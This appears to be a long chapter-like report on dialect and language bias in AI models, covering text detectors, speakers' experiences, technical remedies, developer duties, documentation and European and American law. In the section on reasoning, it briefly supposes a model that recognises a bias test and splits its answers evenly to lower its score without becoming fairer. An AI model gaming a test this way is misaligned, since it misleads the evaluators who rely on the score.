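After a native speaker edited the manuscripts, MAGE flagged fewer of them and Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. The detectors therefore respond to style, but not all to the same features. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it does not show whether detectors flag second-language writers more often. One of its authors works for the editing company.

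GPTZero, a leading commercial detector, did much better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which used it on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and its mistakes were no more common for international applicants or for people who had submitted English test scores. GPTZero's maker gave the researchers free access. Applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so the result may not hold for beginners.

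Admissions staff were less accurate than the software. Isley and colleagues asked five staff members to judge essays, half of which were probably AI-written. Of the essays the staff suspected, GPTZero classified 67.8% as AI-written, so nearly a third of their suspicions probably fell on people who had written their own essays. Staff also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality, so an accurate detector does not help applicants if readers rely on intuition instead.

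The quality of international applicants' essays improved most after ChatGPT's release, but in 2025, 69.3% of these applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero attributed to AI, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. The programme prohibited AI-written essays. In the previous two years, each essay attributed to AI was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. Even if readers identified AI writing perfectly, penalising it would affect international applicants more often.

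### What speakers of stigmatised varieties report

*Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans who used AI writing tools and observed them at work. The participants valued the help with their writing style but felt that "it wasn't built for us". The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions in African American English, and corrected them. Participants described these corrections as hurtful and alienating, and feared that the tools might further marginalise their culture.

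Thirteen interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how many people share it. The complaint also appears in research Ugwuanyi cites on AI-generated voices. Users from the Global South felt alienated by the default voice, and one user called it "not a representation of me".

People may not want a model to imitate their language. The interview study raises doubts about whether an imitation of Black language could be accurate or authentic. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which a linguist asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. ChatGPT exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different variety. In the study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it wrote in AAE.

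Platzgummer and colleagues argue that whether models should handle varieties such as South Tyrolean German and Kurdish is more a political question than a technical one, and they want speakers' communities to control their own language data. Two of them write about varieties they speak themselves. Some of the complaints in the interviews are easier to resolve, because a writing tool can accept a name or leave a phrase alone without imitating anyone.

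## Trials of technical remedies

Researchers have tested remedies that try to reduce bias by changing the training text, the model's internal numbers or the way people use the finished model. Many of these remedies did well on the test they were designed for and less well on a different one.

### Adding text

Even EuroLLM, an earlier model built for Europe, took about half its training text from English and only 9% from all the smaller European languages together. The simplest remedy for a shortage of text in a language is to repeat the available text during training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open-weight model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, which increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. It also gave every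 language an equal share of the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training.

Two professional editors per language then marked mistakes in a few thousand words from each model. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The advantage was smaller in Estonian. However, Gemma 2 scored higher on translated exam questions that test knowledge, with 69.3% to TildeOpen's 59.9%. Tilde had also built a new tokenizer and lacked the resources to train versions without each change, so it is not known which step improved the writing.

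Many dialects have little written text, so some researchers generate it. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on about 365,000 examples from artificial dialogues. Accuracy on the first turn of a conversation rose from 30% to about 90%. But the test used dialogues from the same generator, in the same task formats. The models may have learned the generator's version of a dialect, which could differ from real speech as much as the corporate tweets that pass for African American English (AAE) in web text. Adding dialect examples can also lower accuracy in Standard American English (SAE), according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*.

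### Filtering out propaganda

Tilde also excluded websites that the European Union or national regulators had banned for spreading Russian state propaganda, as the law required. It went further with the remaining Russian pages, using software to sort them into 200 topics according to which words tended to occur together. The team then discarded the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. Discarding these topics removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

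Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by pointing to Russian law. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 restricts what people may publish about LGBT lives. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore mostly express the state's view, regardless of what Russians think. The team also cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach AI training data rather than readers. The researchers who studied Chinese state media had found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to reach training data.

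However, the filter removes text by subject, regardless of viewpoint. It would discard propaganda, but also an exiled journalist's report on the war or a gay Russian's account of growing up, much as C4's word list discarded LGBTQ people's own pages along with pornography. People whom the Russian state had tried to silence would then be missing from the model's Russian training text as well. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

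They also argue that text in their other languages comes from places where people can publish a range of views. But one of those languages is Turkish, and the Oversight Board's test of chatbots counted Turkey among the countries with restrictive speech laws, so a consistent rule would have to consider Turkish pages too.

Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. The team did not test the model for political bias and warns that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests a way to measure the filter's effect. Researchers could train two small models, one with the discarded pages and one without, and ask both the same questions in Russian.

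### Removing gender from word embeddings

An early remedy changed the numbers that represent words. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in an embedding that stood for gender. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". If w is a word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected list is

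w′ = w − (w · g) g.

If the vector for "nurse" is (0.3, 0.8) and the gender direction is (1, 0), removing the component along that direction leaves (0, 0.8). The corrected vector is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that most of the bias remained. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had also leaned female before the correction. A simple classifier could still separate the words that had leaned female from those that had leaned male. The correction had passed its original test because that test measured distance from gendered words, which was what the correction changed.

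### Training a model to rate both varieties alike

Ordinary human feedback left models' covert bias against AAE almost unchanged. Kondapally and colleagues tried a more targeted method. They first measured the bias both when a model assessed each applicant alone and when it compared several at once, because an employer may use a model either way.

They used the 2,019 pairs of tweets from Hofmann and colleagues' study and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rated the content of the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, which formed six opposite pairs such as politeness and rudeness. In one condition the model saw a single tweet, and in the other it saw both versions in one prompt. The main measure was

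d = average of (SAE score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences.

Opposite differences cancel out in d. If one pair scores 4 for SAE and 2 for AAE, and the next scores 2 and 4, d is 0 although the model treated the two dialects unequally in both pairs. The researchers therefore also averaged the differences regardless of direction, which gives 2 in this example.

When the models rated tweets alone, they rated those in Standard American English (SAE) more favourably than those in African American English (AAE) on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The differences grew when the models rated the two versions of a tweet side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes (d) rose by about 52% on average, and it rated SAE tweets 3.31 for articulation and their AAE versions 1.83. In one pair, the AAE version begins "He up stairs right now" and the SAE version "He is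 upstairs right now". Both got 3 for intelligence, but the AAE version got 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2. In the side-by-side condition, telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini which dialect each tweet was in increased the differences further. Comparing tweets increased the differences less in other versions of Llama.

#### Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning

A model is *counterfactually fair* in this sense if its output stays the same when only the group cue changes. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B towards this goal in four steps:

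1. The model rated each SAE tweet alone on the twelve traits.
2. The researchers treated those ratings as the correct ones for both versions of the tweet.
3. They trained the model to give these ratings, using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small set of additional ones. It took about an hour.
4. They tested the new model on tweets that they had kept out of training, both alone and side by side.

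When the model rated tweets one at a time, the difference between the dialects shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it compared tweets side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight, according to the paper's main account. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result. One likely reason for the weaker side-by-side result is that the target ratings came from tweets judged one at a time, so the model may have learned little about comparing two. Training on side-by-side pairs would test this explanation.

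The fine-tuning also made Llama refuse far less often, which may matter more, because declining to rate someone's intelligence from a tweet is often the best response. When shown tweets individually before the fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets, typically with an objection to profiling or judging people. Afterwards it refused 5.5% and 2.9%. The researchers left refusals out of the analysis, so the scores before and after training may cover somewhat different tweets.

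Treating the SAE ratings as correct makes SAE the reference point for AAE. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the SAE ratings for being less negative. They also caution that equal scores can be superficial and leave the source of the bias in place.

An alternative that took less computation than fine-tuning was to add two sentences to the prompt, one noting that different dialects can express the same meaning and one instructing the model not to let dialect influence its ratings. This sometimes reduced the differences more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied more with the wording and from run to run.

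### Steering a model towards a dialect

*Activation steering*, which changes a model's internal values while it runs, again uses the idea of a direction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether it could stop six open-weight models from continuing AAE text in SAE, a different aim from Kondapally and colleagues'.

The researchers gave each model 7,000 pairs of tweets and recorded its internal values after the AAE and SAE versions. The average difference between them is the dialect direction, v. To decide where to apply it, they blurred the AAE words with random noise, restored one layer of the model at a time, and picked the four layers whose restoration moved the model most towards AAE. During use, they changed the values h at each of those layers to

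h′ = h + βwv,

where β is the overall strength and w gives more weight to the layers that matter more.

The main test gave each model the start of an AAE tweet and had it choose between an AAE and an SAE continuation. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised it by 6 to 12 points. When given the start of an SAE tweet, the models chose SAE about as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. But SAE text became harder for the models to predict, by less than 5% for five models and by 19% for Phi-3.

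The improvement also held when three AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They marked the steered text as exaggerated in 5% of cases, compared with 35% for the unsteered text. The raters belonged to the research team, so outside raters should repeat the comparison.

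None of these tests measured what the steered models would infer about the writers. A model that predicts AAE better can still stereotype its speakers, as Hofmann and colleagues found with larger models. Steering also requires access to a model's internal values, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. Anyone with that access can reverse the direction and push AAE writers' text further towards SAE.

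### Reasoning before answering

Many assistants now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested how this affects scores on Bai and colleagues' word association test. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. A score of 1 is the most stereotypical result, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

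| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the more informative of the two large drops because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison is between two models that may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning switch, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

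Across all the models, reasoning reduced bias significantly for ten of the 15 stereotypes. It had the greatest effect on the association of Black people with guilt, followed by the association of men with careers and women with family. It made no significant difference for skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have everyday meanings that are already positive or negative, so a model may not treat those lists as being about people.

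A second experiment used words with no social content. "Cause" is a neutral word that usually appears with bad things, such as damage, while "restore" usually appears with good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model. Reasoning therefore seems to let some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training, rather than weaken associations in general. That would explain why it helps most with the best-known stereotypes.

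A model that recognises the test could also lower its score by dividing the words evenly between the two names, without becoming fairer in other tasks. Apsel and Jones did not test decisions. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit, reasoning did not reliably remove the gap between applicants. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct tests.

### Asking a model to check itself

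A user can ask a model to reconsider its answer without any technical skill. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) borrowed a question that psychologists use to improve human decisions. Hills had ChatGPT-4o label each of 14 words "Sara" or "John", and it chose Sara for all seven family words and John for all seven career words. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that its answer had followed traditional gender-role stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

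Hills repeated this more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar behaviour in Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. But this was a demonstration rather than a trial, because it produced no bias score for a revised list that could be compared with the first. A proper trial would also ask the question after good answers, since a model that doubts every answer doesn't help users identify the bad ones. The method also depends on users thinking to ask. An employer's screening software would have to ask automatically and would need a rule for choosing between the two answers.

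### When identical treatment is the wrong goal

Several of these remedies aim for the same output whichever group a text concerns. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is sometimes a mistake. One of their legal questions concerns a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. Under American law, the store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must reasonably accommodate a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gives the store bad advice. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

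Wang and colleagues' own benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. One score is the share of correct answers to the questions where a difference matters. A second score falls when a model also distinguishes between groups where it should not. They tested ten models and report that existing debiasing methods can make a model worse at recognising relevant differences.

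Some of the questions have factual answers, but others depend on values. One is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts, and the answer counted as correct is "Black Americans". Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject that answer. Wang and colleagues accept that people can dispute the value questions, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging them all.

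In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using four sets of value questions. One kind of prompt had the model answer again, and some versions also told it to remove bias. Another had the model decide whether group membership should matter before it answered. On questions where a difference mattered, this two-step prompt got the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule.

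Their further tests weaken that conclusion. Group membership should have mattered in exactly half the questions, yet Llama 3 8B marked it as relevant in at least 98.9% of them in every set. Nine of the ten models missed the correct share by an average of more than 30 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the models' first-step decisions with wrong ones, the final answers to two of the four sets hardly changed. The prompt made models more likely to treat groups differently without making them good at identifying when they should.

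The same distinction applies to dialect. Two tweets with the same meaning should get the same rating for intelligence, which is the aim of counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. But a model that treated the AAE sentence "I be happy" as "I am happy" would lose the habitual meaning of "be".

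## What developers owe, and what documentation and law require

Nearly every remedy researchers have tried costs money or introduces a new fault. Companies therefore have little reason to adopt one unless they are obliged to, and people disagree about whether they are.

### Is a model only a mirror?

A common defence of developers is that a model mirrors society, including its prejudices. This is partly true. Developers did not invent the idea that African American English (AAE) is bad English, and the adjectives that models attach to it resemble what Americans wrote in 1933.

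But developers make choices that shape a model, so it is more than a mirror. They chose the word list used to remove pages from C4, the examples of good writing used to train Olmo 3's quality filter, and the people who rate answers. Models trained on much the same web text also turn out very differently, as in the experiment with animal stories.

The researchers who traced Chinese state media into training text drew a similar conclusion. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes their advice that AI companies pay more attention to what enters training text in every language. Readers can't tell from a model's output which newspaper a sentence came from.

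Even if a model's bias accurately reflects society's, that could be a poor excuse for it. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline refused to hire men as cabin attendants because passengers preferred women. A federal appeals court accepted that passengers had this preference but ruled against the airline. An employer whose model reproduces other people's prejudice is in much the same position.

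The mirror argument limits what developers owe. They can leave information about old prejudices in a model, as Goldberg wanted, and still be obliged to stop it from affecting a hiring tool's decisions.

### Too many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and warned that people also use the computer as a scapegoat. Language models involve more people than most software, including those who wrote the web pages, those who filtered the text and rated the answers, the company that sells a hiring tool built on the model, and the recruiter who uses it.

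One reply is that people are responsible for harm they could foresee and prevent with reasonable effort, even if others contributed. Dialect bias has been foreseeable since at least 2024, when *Nature* published the study by Hofmann and colleagues. Rita Orji, a researcher on the Nigerian English experiment, told Smith that any organisation offering a model to the public should test it on the dialects its users speak before deployment, not after a complaint.

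European law already applies a foreseeability test to a different harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems built for other purposes, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Legislators could write a similar rule for dialect bias, which researchers can reproduce on demand, but they have not done so.

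Foreseeability is less useful for assigning responsibility when a harm has no single victim or culprit. If millions of people's emails drift towards one style, no company has wronged anyone in particular. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of *structural injustice* for cases like this. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although the landlords and agents she deals with break no law and mostly treat her decently. The harm comes from many people acting normally within a housing market that leaves some people vulnerable to homelessness.

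Young argued that looking for someone to blame is unhelpful here, and that everyone whose actions help sustain the structure shares a responsibility to change it. How much responsibility each bears depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. By that standard, AI companies owe the most because they set the defaults. Employers and users owe something too, as do speakers of stigmatised varieties, whom Young would include because they know the problem best and have the strongest interest in solving it.

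Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that if people never look back, they can neglect their duty for years without anyone being entitled to blame them. Her objection matters for companies, because a developer that promises to do better with each release but never tests its system on dialect deserves some blame.

### Who may correct language?

Some people object to correcting AI systems for bias at all. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats changes made in the name of diversity as a distortion of the truth. Its list of suspect concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A December 2025 order made the same complaint about Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, warning that it might force models to produce false results.

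With C4's word list and Tilde's propaganda filter, a few engineers decided whose writing a model would learn from. People with very different politics have reason to worry about that power.

In *Verbal Hygiene* (1995), the linguist Deborah Cameron argued that people have always tried to improve one another's language, and that those who complain about such efforts usually have a preferred usage of their own. By this reasoning, developers still exercise power if they leave a model's language uncorrected, because the model then favours whoever wrote most of its training text.

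That answers the objection that correction disturbs a neutral state, but it does not settle who should do the correcting. One consideration is whether the correction changes the speaker's words. A developer can stop a model from rating a tenant lower for writing "I be" without changing anyone's speech, but an assistant that rewrites "I be" as "I am" changes the user's words, so the user should be able to refuse. Whether correction produces false results also depends on the case. A model that predicts equal salaries for men and women may well be wrong, but there is nothing false about giving equal ratings to two sentences with the same meaning.

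### What developers write down

Researchers proposed three kinds of document so that outsiders could check developers' choices. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced data statements in 2018. The same year, Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets, modelled on those that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and others introduced model cards in 2019.

| Document | What it describes | What it must contain |
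|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A collection of text or speech | Why its makers chose these texts; the language variety; who the speakers and annotators are; the situation, genre and topics |
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Who made it and why; what it includes and omits; how they collected, cleaned and labelled it; suitable uses; who maintains it |
| Model card | A finished model | Intended uses; training and test data; results for separate groups and combinations of groups; known limits |

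The data statement is the most useful of these for questions about dialect. Whoever writes one must give a code for the regional variety and describe it in words, rather than just entering "English". They would therefore have to disclose that a collection contained almost no AAE.

No developer could record the speakers' ages and backgrounds for billions of web pages, but estimates from a sample, like those of Deas and colleagues, would be a reasonable substitute. Companies have less excuse for leaving out these details about raters, since they or their contractors recruit the raters and can ask them.

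Most companies disclose far less than these documents require. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed which companies they scored and which questions they used. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business.

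OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long "system cards", which are based on model cards, but much of their content is about misuse and loss of control. Anthropic's cards have included results on a benchmark of stereotype questions. GPT-4 also did well on that benchmark despite its biased word associations, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content. California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. Readers could check a list of domains for state newspapers, but not for copies of the newspapers' text on other sites. Developers don't have to report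 in either summary how much African American English a filter discarded.

### Tests by outsiders and by companies

Public audits can change companies' behaviour. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of commercial software that guessed gender from photographs of faces. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The comparison is good evidence that publicity leads the companies it names to improve their products, though the audits tested face analysis rather than language systems.

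Outside auditors of a language model can examine only what the company lets people see. Companies often hide the probabilities a model assigns to words, which can reveal covert bias even when the final text looks fair. Auditors of a hiring tool may have no access at all, because only employers can buy it.

Companies also test their own models, and recently they have concentrated on politics. In October 2025 OpenAI described an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with questions on each topic worded to reflect different political slants. OpenAI checked the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of bias.

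Anthropic published its method the following month. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a party's health policy, and checked whether both got equally good help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic used Claude as the judge, though it released the test so that others could repeat it. The test ranked a competitor first, so it at least did not simply favor Anthropic's own model. Both tests mainly concern American politics and measure even-handedness between two parties, which is little evidence of how a model treats people whom neither party mentions. Developers could use nearly the same software to test how models respond to dialect, replacing the opposing political sides with SAE and AAE versions of one request.

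### Language data that speakers control

Some communities control the data themselves. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases in Māori. About 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build a speech recogniser. Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and does not regard itself as their owner. It decides who may use them and requires that the benefits go to Māori.

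Te Hiku's licence protects the recordings it holds, but not the Māori language itself. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku objected, but its licence did not apply to recordings it did not hold.

Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, has mostly chosen to share its work openly. More than 400 people in at least 20 countries contributed to its early paper on machine translation. Speakers took part as translators and evaluators as well as programmers, and the group released data and models for anyone to use. This helps African researchers who could not afford to buy data, but it helps foreign companies just as much, without requiring anything from them. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria have drafted a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in developing countries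 free access and requires others to offer something in return.

AAE has no broadcaster or government supporting it. The closest equivalent is Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, which worked with Google to collect 600 hours of AAE speech from people in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may use them. But it can't speak for all AAE speakers, and some of them may not want companies to have such recordings on any terms.

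### European law

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. Article 10 requires providers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must also suit the people and places the system is meant for, so a provider selling to Bavarian employers might reasonably conclude that its data should include Bavarian dialect.

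These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, education and credit, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay solves nothing and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

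Other parts of the new regulation already apply, including Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. It covers employers and makers of ordinary AI systems as well as providers of high-risk ones. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a limit of strict necessity, and the final text includes one. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Matched guise tests need no personal data, so privacy law does not prevent a company from running them. Outside the high-risk category, however, Article 4a allows companies to look for bias but does not require them to.

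The regulation also addresses the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to the maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the maker needs, and authorities can fine it if it does not. Bodies that enforce equality law may request the documents regulators hold.

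None of this makes dialect a protected characteristic. EU equality law covers ethnic origin, but in 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart held that being East German was not an ethnic origin. The applicant had got her CV back with "Ossi", slang for an East German, and a minus sign written on it. A Bavarian whom GPT-5 Mini describes as uneducated would probably face the same difficulty in claiming ethnic discrimination.

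### American law

#### Can dialect stand in for race?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can prove discrimination in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means the employer treated someone worse because of race. *Disparate impact* means a neutral-looking rule excludes one group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. Covert bias fits disparate impact better, because it may occur without anyone intending to discriminate.

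In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases wherever possible. Workers can still bring these claims themselves, but they must find their own lawyers and statisticians.

US law gives people some protection from discrimination based on how they speak. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines count linguistic characteristics as part of national origin. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), an appeals court agreed that employers may not use accent as a cover for national origin discrimination, but ruled against a Filipino applicant because it accepted that his accent would interfere with the job. In a 1979 education law case, a judge in Ann Arbor, Michigan, ordered a school district to take account of Black children's home language when teaching them to read.

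No comparable ruling establishes that penalising AAE in hiring is race discrimination. In the closest precedent, a federal appeals court in 2016 rejected the claim of a Black woman who lost a job offer because she would not cut her dreadlocks. It held that Title VII protects traits people cannot change, but not cultural practices associated with a race. Dialect is harder to change than hair, especially for adults, so a court could treat it differently. California's employment rules offer a more direct way to challenge such penalties. Since October 2025 they have defined a *proxy* as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which describes AAE well.

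#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its hiring software. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that some rejections came within minutes of his applying. Workday is not the employer, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 Lin let people over 40 join the age claim. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools in the relevant period.

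On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Lin also ruled that California law can apply even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers continue. A claim concerning Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

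The argument about employment gaps is the most relevant to dialect because it also concerns a neutral feature that reveals a protected characteristic. But a judge who declines to dismiss a claim has decided only that it can proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That statement could be sincere and the ranking could still disadvantage AAE speakers if the model counts standard grammar as a qualification.

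#### New York City and Colorado

Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

The law covers sex, race and their combinations, and sets no minimum ratio. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies.

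Even a proper audit can miss discrimination by dialect. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and 100 of the Black applicants write with features of AAE. The tool rejects all 100 and selects half of everyone else. It selects 450 Black applicants and 500 white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. Regulators have traditionally worried about ratios below 0.80, so this tool would look acceptable.

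In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination, which included a duty of reasonable care, but the state never enforced it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general held off after a federal lawsuit while legislators prepared a replacement. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

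The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* relies more on disclosure than on prevention. Developers of tools used in decisions about people must give their customers a description of the training data, the tool's known limits and instructions for human review. Employers, landlords, lenders and others must tell people when such a tool materially influences a decision about them. If they refuse someone, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

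The law lets people correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not a low mark for professionalism. It also exempts systems that only summarise applications for a human reader, without ranking or assessing anyone, although Nghiem and colleagues found that the wording of such summaries varied with the applicant's name.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before it acts. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, which covers less than half a full-time post. Businesses still consider the start too abrupt, and Crenshaw (2026) asked for twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office kept the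 date in its October draft and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a category that will rarely include dialect bias.

California's rules on automated decisions start the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's apply whenever the tool's output affects the decision. But people covered by California's rules can find out what the tool's specific output about them was and how the tool produced it, which would help someone who suspects they were turned down for a job because of their grammar.

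#### Ideology in federal contracts

The July 2025 order on "woke AI" applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Suppliers must make their models truthful and ideologically neutral, and may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can see them. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to add these terms to contracts and update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Agencies must also obtain documents such as model cards and give users a way to report bad answers.

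An administration hostile to much fairness research thus made one of that field's main inventions a condition of selling to the government. Whether the order reduces or introduces bias depends on who judges neutrality, and the government, as the customer, is the judge. Companies rarely want to maintain a separate model for one buyer, so the terms could also affect the answers other users get.

### One rejected applicant

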